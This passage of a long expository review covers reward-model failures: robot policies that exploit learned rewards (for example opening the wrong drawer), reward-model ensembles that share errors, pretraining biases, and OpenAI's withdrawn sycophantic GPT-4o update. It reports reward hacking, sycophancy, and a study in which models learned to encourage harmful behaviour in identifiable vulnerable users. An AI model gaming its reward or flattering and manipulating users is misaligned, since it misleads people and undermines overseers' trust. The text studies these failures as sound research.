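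The next experiments added errors to the labels. The simulated voters sometimes got close calls wrong, gave less weight to early events, skipped pairs in which both recordings were poor, or reversed 10% of their votes. Policies got much worse, but test accuracy stayed high. With two of the four kinds of error, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than a model with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

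Comparing the learned rewards directly with the true reward helps explain this. Tien and colleagues did so with EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of situations. In the feeding task, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training data than the one learned from perfect labels (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165), but farther from it in the situations that came up during policy training (0.164 against 0.130).

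In the hidden-feature experiment, the reward model could not observe the food. The robot learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth without keeping the food on it, and its success rate fell to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time, so the task was still possible.

With all features visible, the learned reward in this experiment led to 97% success, compared with 60% in the main results. The larger reward network probably explains the difference, since feeding with the largest dataset was the only case where performance rose steadily with network size. In the reaching task, however, increasing the network size helped at first and then made performance worse than with the smallest network.

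Two other remedies failed. Tien and colleagues penalised the policy for leaving the training data, using a second network to estimate how far it had moved from that data. The policy learned to exploit that network as well, and performance got worse. They also added comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour over 50 rounds of training, but the policy still performed poorly. They call this second attempt preliminary, so it is only weak evidence against collecting new comparisons.

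The main limitation of the study is that programmed rewards, not people, supplied all the labels, and formulas supplied the errors. This allowed Tien and colleagues to measure the damage exactly, but real people make other kinds of mistakes and may notice things that no programmer included. A person would probably object if they saw the robot move a spoon behind a patient's head, but the recordings hardly ever showed this.

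Later work has reproduced the problem in simpler settings. In one of the grid worlds from *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024), the system carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples during movement and settles when the system stops. If most recordings end with a stop at the goal, still water predicts success, and the reward model may learn to reward still water anywhere. In runs that differed only in their random seed, some models learned the wrong goal and others did not.

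People can also give reasons for their votes. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a method that trains on both comparisons and reasons, and reports much less confusion from irrelevant features. For the feeding robot, a reason like "the spoon stayed close to the mouth" would favour absolute distance over signed distance.

### A paintbrush and some modelling clay

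The feeding robot misread a feature it had seen many times. Robots outside the laboratory also encounter objects that were not in their training data. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) give the example of a person who shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The robot may learn a reward for packing paintbrushes when the person meant art supplies. That reward may then give modelling clay an arbitrary value.

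GIFT leaves the learned reward unchanged and changes the description of the new scene. It gives a language model, GPT-4o, descriptions of movements the person preferred and of default movements in the same scenes. The language model compares the two to infer an intent, such as packing art supplies. It then matches each new object to a training object that plays the same role under that intent, such as clay to a paintbrush, or labels it a distractor. The robot applies the old reward to the relabelled scene.

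The person's intent matters because matching objects by appearance or name gives the wrong match. A dish scrubber looks more like a paintbrush than clay does, and the word "toothbrush" is closer to "paintbrush" than "clay" is. If the person had wanted to set aside only painting supplies, clay would be a distractor too.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, measuring how often the reward ranked the preferred movement in a pair higher. GIFT beat the next best method by about 20% on packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer, and by about 7% on two simpler tasks. One of the methods they compared it with used the same language model without the inferred intent. In tests on a physical arm, GIFT also favoured the clay, and it favoured an iPhone when the person wanted valuables stored.

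These results depend on what the language model infers. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred intent may be too broad or too narrow, and that GIFT neither reports a calibrated confidence nor abstains when the inference is uncertain. GIFT also needs accurate descriptions of the objects. If the language model wrongly labels an object as a distractor, the robot treats something the person cares about as irrelevant.

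Amin and colleagues also derive an error bound, which limits the gap between the score after matching and the score the old reward would have given the new scene directly. They call that direct score arbitrary, so a small gap does not show that the new score is right.

### Robot reward models on unfamiliar tasks

To avoid learning a new reward for each task, researchers have recently built general-purpose reward models, which take a video and an instruction and score how well the robot carried out the instruction. These are vision-language models, often with extra training on robot data, and they are normally used on unfamiliar tasks.

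*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 robot episodes, using a scale from 1 to 5. Accuracy varied greatly between robots and scenes. GPT-5 was off by 0.28 points on average in one subset and by 1.37 in another.

Lee and colleagues also trained their own models, and one experiment shows how a large dataset can have thin coverage. Public robot data consist mostly of successes. They trained one version of the model on those successes plus real attempts, good and bad, from a single type of robot. For another version, they added artificial failures, made by cutting videos short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. On the single type of robot, the two versions had almost the same average error, 0.80 and 0.81. On the whole benchmark, the average error was 1.45 without the artificial failures and 0.85 with them.

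Training on real failures also helps. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on over a million recordings, including many failed attempts, and tested it on 976 recordings from outside the training data. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing, to measure how well it ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts. Robometer scored 0.64, and 0.54 when trained without the failed attempts, while the two RoboReward models scored 0.47 and 0.50. They also found that RoboReward often gave its maximum score to a robot that picked up the wrong object.

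Reward models make larger errors on harder tasks. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three other reward models with human evaluators. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52% to 62% for using tools (guessing would give 50%). In one video, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl after being told not to, and all three models gave it high rewards.

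Better general models have since narrowed the gap. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *D&A* that vision-language models tend to assume success. They asked GPT-5.3 to score a video of a robot "unfolding" a shirt when the robot was actually folding it, and the model wrote code that rewarded any movement in the picture. In their method, a model first describes the video without seeing the instruction, and a separate call then judges the description against an explicit standard of success. On a new test of 54 recordings, the method reached a Kendall's tau of 0.67, against 0.56 for Robometer and 0.43 for RoboReward. With GPT-6 Astra as the underlying model, it had the best results on all three benchmarks they used. It is still weak on details that are hard to put into words, such as exact distances.

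A reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings partly predicts how well the policy trained on it performs. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between the two. But an average can hide a particular kind of failure. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *CriticHack*, where they used Robometer to train a robot to open the middle of three drawers.

Training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer, which was the wrong one, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. The same problem appeared on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures went from 8% to 24% after training on Robometer and to 10% after training on the simulator's record.

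Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most of the failures were attempts that made little progress, which are easy to recognise. When the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula for training with a KL penalty, which multiplies each outcome's starting probability by e^(r/τ). When the penalty is strong, outcomes that score above the average become more common. Before training, Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 for all attempts together, so training made both more common even though wrong-drawer attempts scored slightly lower than successes.

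Engineers can use this to check for problems before training by scoring the initial policy's attempts and seeing whether a known type of failure scores higher than the attempts it would replace. The check was correct in all nine studies, and in seven of them the prediction was made in advance. In one study, a block-stacking task, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69%, as predicted.

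They also found a repair that works in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object the instruction does not mention to its original place, and the reward model scores the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then gets no extra reward, and training no longer makes it more common. Both the check and the repair address a failure somebody has already identified. An engineer who had not thought of the upper drawer would have had no reason to count those attempts separately.

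## Twenty-five reward models that agree in testing and disagree after training

In the drawer experiment, an engineer could predict the failure only after somebody had thought of the upper drawer. An ensemble is meant to provide a warning that doesn't depend on such foresight. Engineers train several reward models on the same votes and compare their scores. If the votes determine how good an answer is, the models should score it similarly. Otherwise, each model's score depends on accidents of its training, so the scores should differ, and their spread measures epistemic uncertainty.

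In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on language models at Google. They found that reward models disagree about many doubtful answers, and that combining their scores corrects part of the error. But some errors produce no disagreement because every model makes them.

### Five pretrainings and five fine-tunings

A language reward model is first pretrained to predict text, in this case by filling in words missing from web pages, and then fine-tuned to predict people's votes. Most ensembles start from one pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning, because pretraining takes a lot of compute. Gleave and Irving reported disappointing results from such an ensemble in 2022, and suspected that its members were too alike.

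Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times, changing only the random seed. The seed sets the network's initial parameters and the sample of web text it reads. They then fine-tuned each of the five models five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models.

They did this at three model sizes and for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant in a conversation, and summarising news articles without adding unsupported claims. For the first two tasks, the reward models learned from human comparisons. For the third, they learned from examples labelled by whether one text supports another. The table gives the average accuracy of the 25 models on held-out data, with the standard deviation across them:

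| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Conversation | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

An engineer looking at these results would have little reason to prefer one of the 25 models to another. But equally accurate models can make different mistakes. Two models that each judge about 71% of pairs correctly could in principle disagree on as many as 58% of them.

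### The best of sixteen answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The language model doesn't change. A larger n makes it more likely that the reward model scores one of the answers too highly. The KL divergence of the selected answers' distribution from the language model's own distribution is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64.

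When choosing among 16 summaries, two of the largest reward models picked the same one 57% of the time if they started from the same pretrained model and 40% if they did not. In the conversation task, the figures were 55% and 44%. Picking at random would give 6%. Some of this disagreement was already present with only two summaries to choose from, when models with different pretraining picked different ones 22% of the time.

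The disagreement also shows that the winning scores were inflated. The best of 64 summaries scored 2.2 points above an average summary on the reward model that picked it. The gain was 2.0 points on reward models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning, and 1.7 points on models with different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore depended on which model picked the summary. An engineer who checked the result with a second model fine-tuned from the same pretrained network would miss much of this inflation, because models that share pretraining share many of their overestimates.

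Reinforcement learning goes further than best-of-n selection because it changes the policy. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, and a small τ weakens that penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarisation policies this way, each on one reward model. Every 2,000 steps they sampled five summaries of each post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings drifted apart during training, most of all when τ was small and when the two reward models had different pretraining.

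### What five reward models add

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models that differed either in their pretraining or only in their fine-tuning. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The last method lowers an answer's score when the models disagree about it.

Combining scores raises the same reference-point problem as in Lavaland, because each member's scores for a prompt can all be shifted by a different constant. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues penalised the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which keeps every member's scores centred near 0.

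Ensembles improved best-of-n selection. The table gives win rates for the largest reward models, with each ensemble's scores averaged. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge, a bigger T5 reward model, scores the selected answer above one from the starting policy.

| Reward model | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Conversation, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
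| Five models, varied fine-tuning | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five models, varied pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Varying the pretraining helped more than varying the fine-tuning alone. Size also mattered. For Reddit summaries, a single reward model with 3 billion parameters did as well as five combined models with varied pretraining and 770 million parameters each (85.3% against 85.0%). How the scores were combined made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

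The bigger T5 model was trained on the same votes as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those votes, as a judge. Ensembles again did better than single models, although the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly in best-of-n selection for conversation. PaLM 2's judgements also showed more overoptimisation than the bigger T5 model's scores did.

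Reinforcement learning shows more clearly how much protection an ensemble gives. These are the bigger T5 model's average scores for conversation policies trained on the smallest reward models:

| Penalty strength τ | Single model | Five, varied fine-tuning | Five, varied pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a single reward model, quality falls as soon as the penalty drops below 0.1. With an ensemble of reward models that had varied pretraining, quality improves until the penalty reaches 0.05 and then falls, so the policy can move further before it deteriorates. With the largest reward models, the ensembles' scores are still rising at 0.01, the weakest penalty tested, while the single model's have begun to fall.

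*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why averaging reward models helps. It proves that training on a learned reward also raises the true reward if the two rewards are close on the starting policy's outputs, and it derives how fast averaging several reward models narrows the gap between the learned and true rewards. Averaging reduces only errors that differ between the models and cancel out.

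### Lists, long summaries and missing numbers

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five unwanted changes that the ensembles had failed to prevent. The first was that the policy wrote more lists. In the conversation data, about 8% of the answers were lists, and the share was roughly the same among the answers people preferred and those they rejected. After reinforcement learning on the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Training on three of the five members individually had the same effect.

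Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but even the summaries they preferred were far shorter than those the policy wrote after training. News summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer that could be false. Ensembles gave little benefit on this task, and Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that such an easy strategy was available to every model.

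They conclude that all the members rewarded these changes, so combining the members' scores could not stop the policy from making them. The members may still disagree about how much better a very long summary is, but a simple example shows why this disagreement helps little.

Suppose five reward models score a summary by its length, with weights of 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1 for each extra sentence. They predict that between 71% and 75% of people will prefer a summary that is one sentence longer, and that between 98.9% and 99.6% will prefer one that is five sentences longer. The predictions agree more closely for the larger difference, even if people have only compared summaries that differ by a sentence or so. Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their mean doesn't solve the problem, because the standard deviation is 7% of the mean at every length. The corrected score still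 rises by 0.93 with each sentence.

Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where a vote could go either way, but underestimated it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning pushes a policy away from the boundary, towards answers that get very high scores. Differences between the members' scores would be a useful warning there if the members had learned different rules, such as rewarding length and rewarding coverage of the main points, but not if they had all learned to reward length.

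### The error that averaging leaves behind

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out which errors an ensemble can remove and which it can detect. In the simplest version, each reward model's error on an answer is the sum of two independent parts. One part, c, is the same for every model, and the other, u, is particular to each model. For an ensemble of J models that takes the mean score,

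variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. Adding models shrinks the individual part of the error and leaves the shared part unchanged. Disagreement depends only on the individual part.

If the shared and individual parts of each model's error both have a variance of 0.5, the variance of the mean's error is 1 for a single model, 0.6 for five models and never less than 0.5, however many models are averaged. The expected disagreement among five models is 0.4. If the variance of the shared error rises from 0.5 to 5, the variance of the mean's error rises from 0.6 to 5.1 but the disagreement is still 0.4, so low disagreement is no evidence that the mean is accurate.

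No formula that uses only these scores can detect an error that all the models share. Suppose every reward model gives long answers two extra points. Long answers may really be two points better, or all the models may overrate them by two points, and the scores would be the same either way. Distinguishing the two cases requires information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about the errors. The delivery robot's weight on children presents the same difficulty.

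Afrin and Shihab also calculate how badly a shared error can mislead best-of-n selection. Leaving aside errors that affect all answers to a prompt equally, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

√(2v ln n),

where v measures the variability of the mean's error. In the example with equal parts, choosing among 64 answers gives a limit of 2.9 for a single reward model and 2.2 for five, and adding more models never brings it below 2.0. The average loss of true quality, compared with the best of the 64 answers, is at most twice the limit.

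The result assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. Measuring the variance does not establish this, because the measurements may miss rare extreme errors. If the search reacts to earlier scores, the condition must hold again at every step. Afrin and Shihab therefore exclude a policy that keeps changing as it trains against the reward models, which is the kind of training that produced the lists and long summaries.

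Estimating v is also difficult because it requires an outside measure of quality, and random errors in that measure look exactly like an error shared by all the reward models. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them must measure quality poorly on open-ended prompts.

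Their experiments agree with the theory but are small. Four reward models from three families reduced the error only about as much as 1.5 independent models would have. Another test involved choosing among 32 attempts at each of 120 school maths problems. An ensemble of five chose a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than its members did on average, and it overrated its choices less. No more complex way of combining the scores clearly chose better answers than the plain mean. The small language model that wrote the attempts got only 3% of them right, which left little room for improvement. Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee that needs weaker assumptions, but it was uninformative with their 80 pairs of answers and would have needed about 100,000.

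Language models that act as judges share errors too, even when they come from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common human label.

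The judges' errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.39. Under a standard formula from survey statistics, k such judges are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was correct 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality. On RewardBench, a benchmark in which the judge picks the better of two answers, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

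Training a policy against a panel exposes these shared errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school maths problems, with several other models judging its solutions. Its accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the panel's reward kept rising, because the policy had found patterns of reasoning that most judges accepted even when the answer was wrong. The same happened with a single judge, and the panel only made the reward curve smoother.

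### What fills the gap

Some shared errors come from the votes the reward models were trained on. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that reward models overrate length because longer answers in the training data also tend to be more comprehensive. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models usually rely on several such features, and argues that correcting for one shifts optimization pressure onto the others. For instance, a length penalty could leave a policy free to exploit formatting.

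The lists are harder to explain from the votes, because people had chosen lists about as often as they had rejected them. Pretraining may be part of the explanation. In the delivery example, the weight on children stayed at its starting value of 0 because no vote affected it. A language reward model starts as a pretrained language model, so its starting values already encode many associations from web text. The reward model may keep those associations where the votes give no guidance. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test this explanation for the lists, but two later audits found clear traces of pretraining in reward models.

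*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores that ten public reward models gave to every possible one-token answer to a question. The main question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary. The reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were built on either Google's Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, or Meta's Llama 3, which has about 128,000.

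Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE" and the one built on Llama gave its highest to "freedom". The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to words for violence, slurs and profanities, while the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Adding the asterisks that mark bold type to either side of "LOVE" raised the Gemma model's score for it from 4.6 points to 9.0.

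Troublingly, several ordinary words for minority groups ranked close to the bottom, and "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring short answers for both the greatest thing and the worst thing. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words occur mostly in rejected answers in the training data, because people write about these groups so often in hateful text. If so, neutral mentions would be too rare for a reward model to learn that the words themselves are harmless.

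The audit also found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones, as expected if a model's familiarity with a word affected its reward. Positive words are more common in English, which explains part of the effect. After correcting for this, the audit still found the effect in two of the ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing, in five for the "greatest" and in eight for the "worst".

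To compare the reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things, people or concepts and choose which they rank higher. It had collected 1.8 million choices from about 12,500 visitors. The average Kendall's tau was 0.29 between a reward model's ranking and the visitors' ranking, and 0.55 between the rankings of two reward models. The models' rankings were thus closer to one another than to the visitors', as they would be if the models shared errors. For example, visitors ranked "Universe" first out of some 7,500 items, and the models ranked it around 320th. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, and the models ranked it about 6,600th.

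This comparison has weaknesses. The visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the reward models did not. They also stated their own preferences, while the models were given a general question. Some of the high agreement between reward models could also reflect sound judgements that these visitors did not share.

### Love, freedom and 100,000 comparisons

The second audit, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the difference between "love" and "freedom" was a coincidence. It used ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It measured values with a psychologists' dictionary of words for agency, such as "success" and "skills", and for communion, such as "friends" and "relationships".

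For positive questions, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed for negative questions. The difference was medium-sized by the usual standard (a Cohen's d of about 0.4). On average, a Gemma model's ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama model's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

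Christian and colleagues found the same split in the language models before they were trained as reward models. Given the same questions, Llama assigned relatively higher probabilities to agency words and Gemma to communion words, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in those that were only pretrained.

They also compared the models using the idea behind DPO, which treats a change in an answer's probability as a reward. The logarithm of the ratio between Llama's probability and Gemma's shows which answers would need higher rewards to turn Gemma into Llama. With a weighting that keeps very improbable tokens from dominating, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama with a Gemma model. The gap generally grew with model size.

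The developers of the finished reward models had used various data and methods, so none of this proves that pretraining caused the difference between the models. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own on the same comparisons with the same settings, starting from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. With a dataset of 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start and stopped narrowing after about a third of the training.

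They varied the size of a second dataset from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. More data reduced the gap between the two reward models, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring them close together. The choice of dataset made little difference. The comparisons covered all sorts of requests, and probably few had much to do with the relative merits of love and freedom. The 100,000 figure is therefore better evidence of how slowly general preference data affect a reward model's view of such a question than of how many judgments on that specific question would settle it.

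A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma model did, and 100,000 comparisons didn't close its gap to the other two. Two reward models from another developer still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that developer had used a method designed to preserve abilities from pretraining. Christian and colleagues fine-tuned their models with low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a relatively small set of added parameters. Full fine-tuning might erase more of the original preferences.

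One-word answers are an unusual test, but the 2025 audit also used an automated search to find longer high-scoring answers, and they showed similar patterns. Neither audit trained a language model on these rewards to see whether it would talk more about freedom or love. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy would complicate such an experiment, because the result would also depend on which answers pretraining had made more likely.

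### Mixing base models

If pretraining affects reward models in this way, an ensemble built on several base models should have more varied errors than one built on a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since pretraining with a new seed and a new sample of the same web text was enough to improve an ensemble. Public reward models have been less varied than their number suggests. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 used a version of Llama 3, although replacing it with the best model of similar size improved performance by 3% to 14%.

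It is unclear how much mixing model families would help. Kohli's nine judges came from seven families and still shared most of their errors. Afrin and Shihab could not compare mixed pairs with pairs from one family because both of their two-model ensembles came from the same family.

Mixing reward models built on different base models may also have a drawback. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports reinforcement learning runs with 17 reward models, all starting from the same policy. Reward models built on a different base model from the policy's often failed to improve it, even when they had scored very well on the benchmark. In best-of-n selection, where the policy doesn't change, benchmark scores remained a good guide to performance. Those experiments used one reward model at a time, so they don't show whether averaging reward models built on several base models would train a policy better than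 the individual models do.

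## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed what they told it, even when that could hurt them, a preference it had learned partly from users' ratings. Unlike the experimental policies that learned to write lists and long summaries, this model was in a product that about 500 million people used every week. OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

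### A new reward signal

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer. The weights on these signals shape the model's behaviour. Engineers often test small changes to training separately, then combine them into one update.

The April update combined changes to memory, data freshness and the use of feedback, among others. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

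The new version did well in offline tests, including most tests of its behaviour, and in an A/B test with a small group of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

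OpenAI wrote that some of its expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly "off" and worried about its tone, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and opened a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never entered the formal test results.

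OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between favourable results and the testers' impressions. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was also poorly suited to catching this mistake. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Because the model had been trained partly to earn thumbs-ups, the test could show that training had worked but not that thumbs-ups were a poor thing to train for.

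### From release to withdrawal

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, and complaints followed over the weekend. Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* describes a user who said ChatGPT had praised their decision to stop taking medication. Screenshots appeared to show it praising someone for getting angry at a person who had asked for directions, and someone else for saving a toaster from a runaway trolley at the expense of several animals. These are users' own reports, and OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case.

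By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Free users got the older version first and paying users followed on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

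OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and these included the restored version from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept that version because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes.

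How much sycophancy a test catches depends on how it defines the term. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) focuses on a model endorsing a false belief that the user has revealed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also includes affirming what the user did, which may involve no fact to check. The praise for saving the toaster counts as sycophancy only under the broader definition.

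GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. It gave over two-thirds fewer sycophantic answers than earlier versions, according to OpenAI figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*. Commercial pressure to please users remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

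### Many ratings of single answers

OpenAI has not published how many ratings it used, but it probably had no shortage. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) found that people gave a Love reaction (a heart emoji) to about 0.1% of a chatbot's messages. At that rate, OpenAI would collect half a million ratings a week even if each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users received only one answer.

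The ratings did not cover later effects. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about one answer, usually soon after reading it. A person who wants to stop taking medication may like an answer that praises the decision and fall ill a month later, but the rating will still be positive. OpenAI similarly said in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

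In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with either a sycophantic chatbot or one less ready to take their side. Compared with the other group, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality, felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A reward model fitted to the quality ratings would favour the sycophantic version. The experiment is evidence that ratings can conflict with effects on people, but it measured intentions immediately after the conversation, so it does not show how long those effects last.

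Averages can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose an update pleases 3 more users in every 100 but seriously misleads 1 in 1,000, or 500,000 people out of 500 million users. Even if everyone it misled switched from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, the share of satisfied users would still rise by about 2.9 percentage points.

Training can even concentrate harm on a small minority of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded a chatbot therapist for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when such users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage the behaviour, while it treated the others appropriately. The trained models often did no worse than before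 on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Real users are more varied, and the simulation made the vulnerable users recognisable, so the 2% is not an estimate for ChatGPT.

### Would longer-term ratings help?

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Return use is the obvious measure because a company can log it automatically, but it can favor sycophantic models. HH had already done well on daily return, and participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to use the sycophantic model again.

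Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Ash, a mental health chatbot, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. They trained a model to predict how users would behave after each answer, including whether they would return days later. They then used its predictions to choose among candidate answers in conversations with simulated users.

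Choosing answers only by whether the user was predicted to return worked poorly, because a single answer hardly affects whether someone comes back days later. Choosing by a combination of 26 signals, including insight, appreciation and complaints, raised predicted retention more than twice as much. Yet choosing only for the user's agreement achieved 95% of that gain. Users also wrote shorter messages to policies that optimized such signals. Signs of distress fell too, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as people disclosing less rather than feeling better.

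A policy trained on the combination increased retention in a live trial. The trial did not measure changes in users' depression symptoms, which is hard to do at that scale. Data on return visits cover a longer period, but they still leave out much of what matters to the person.

### What OpenAI did and did not establish about the cause

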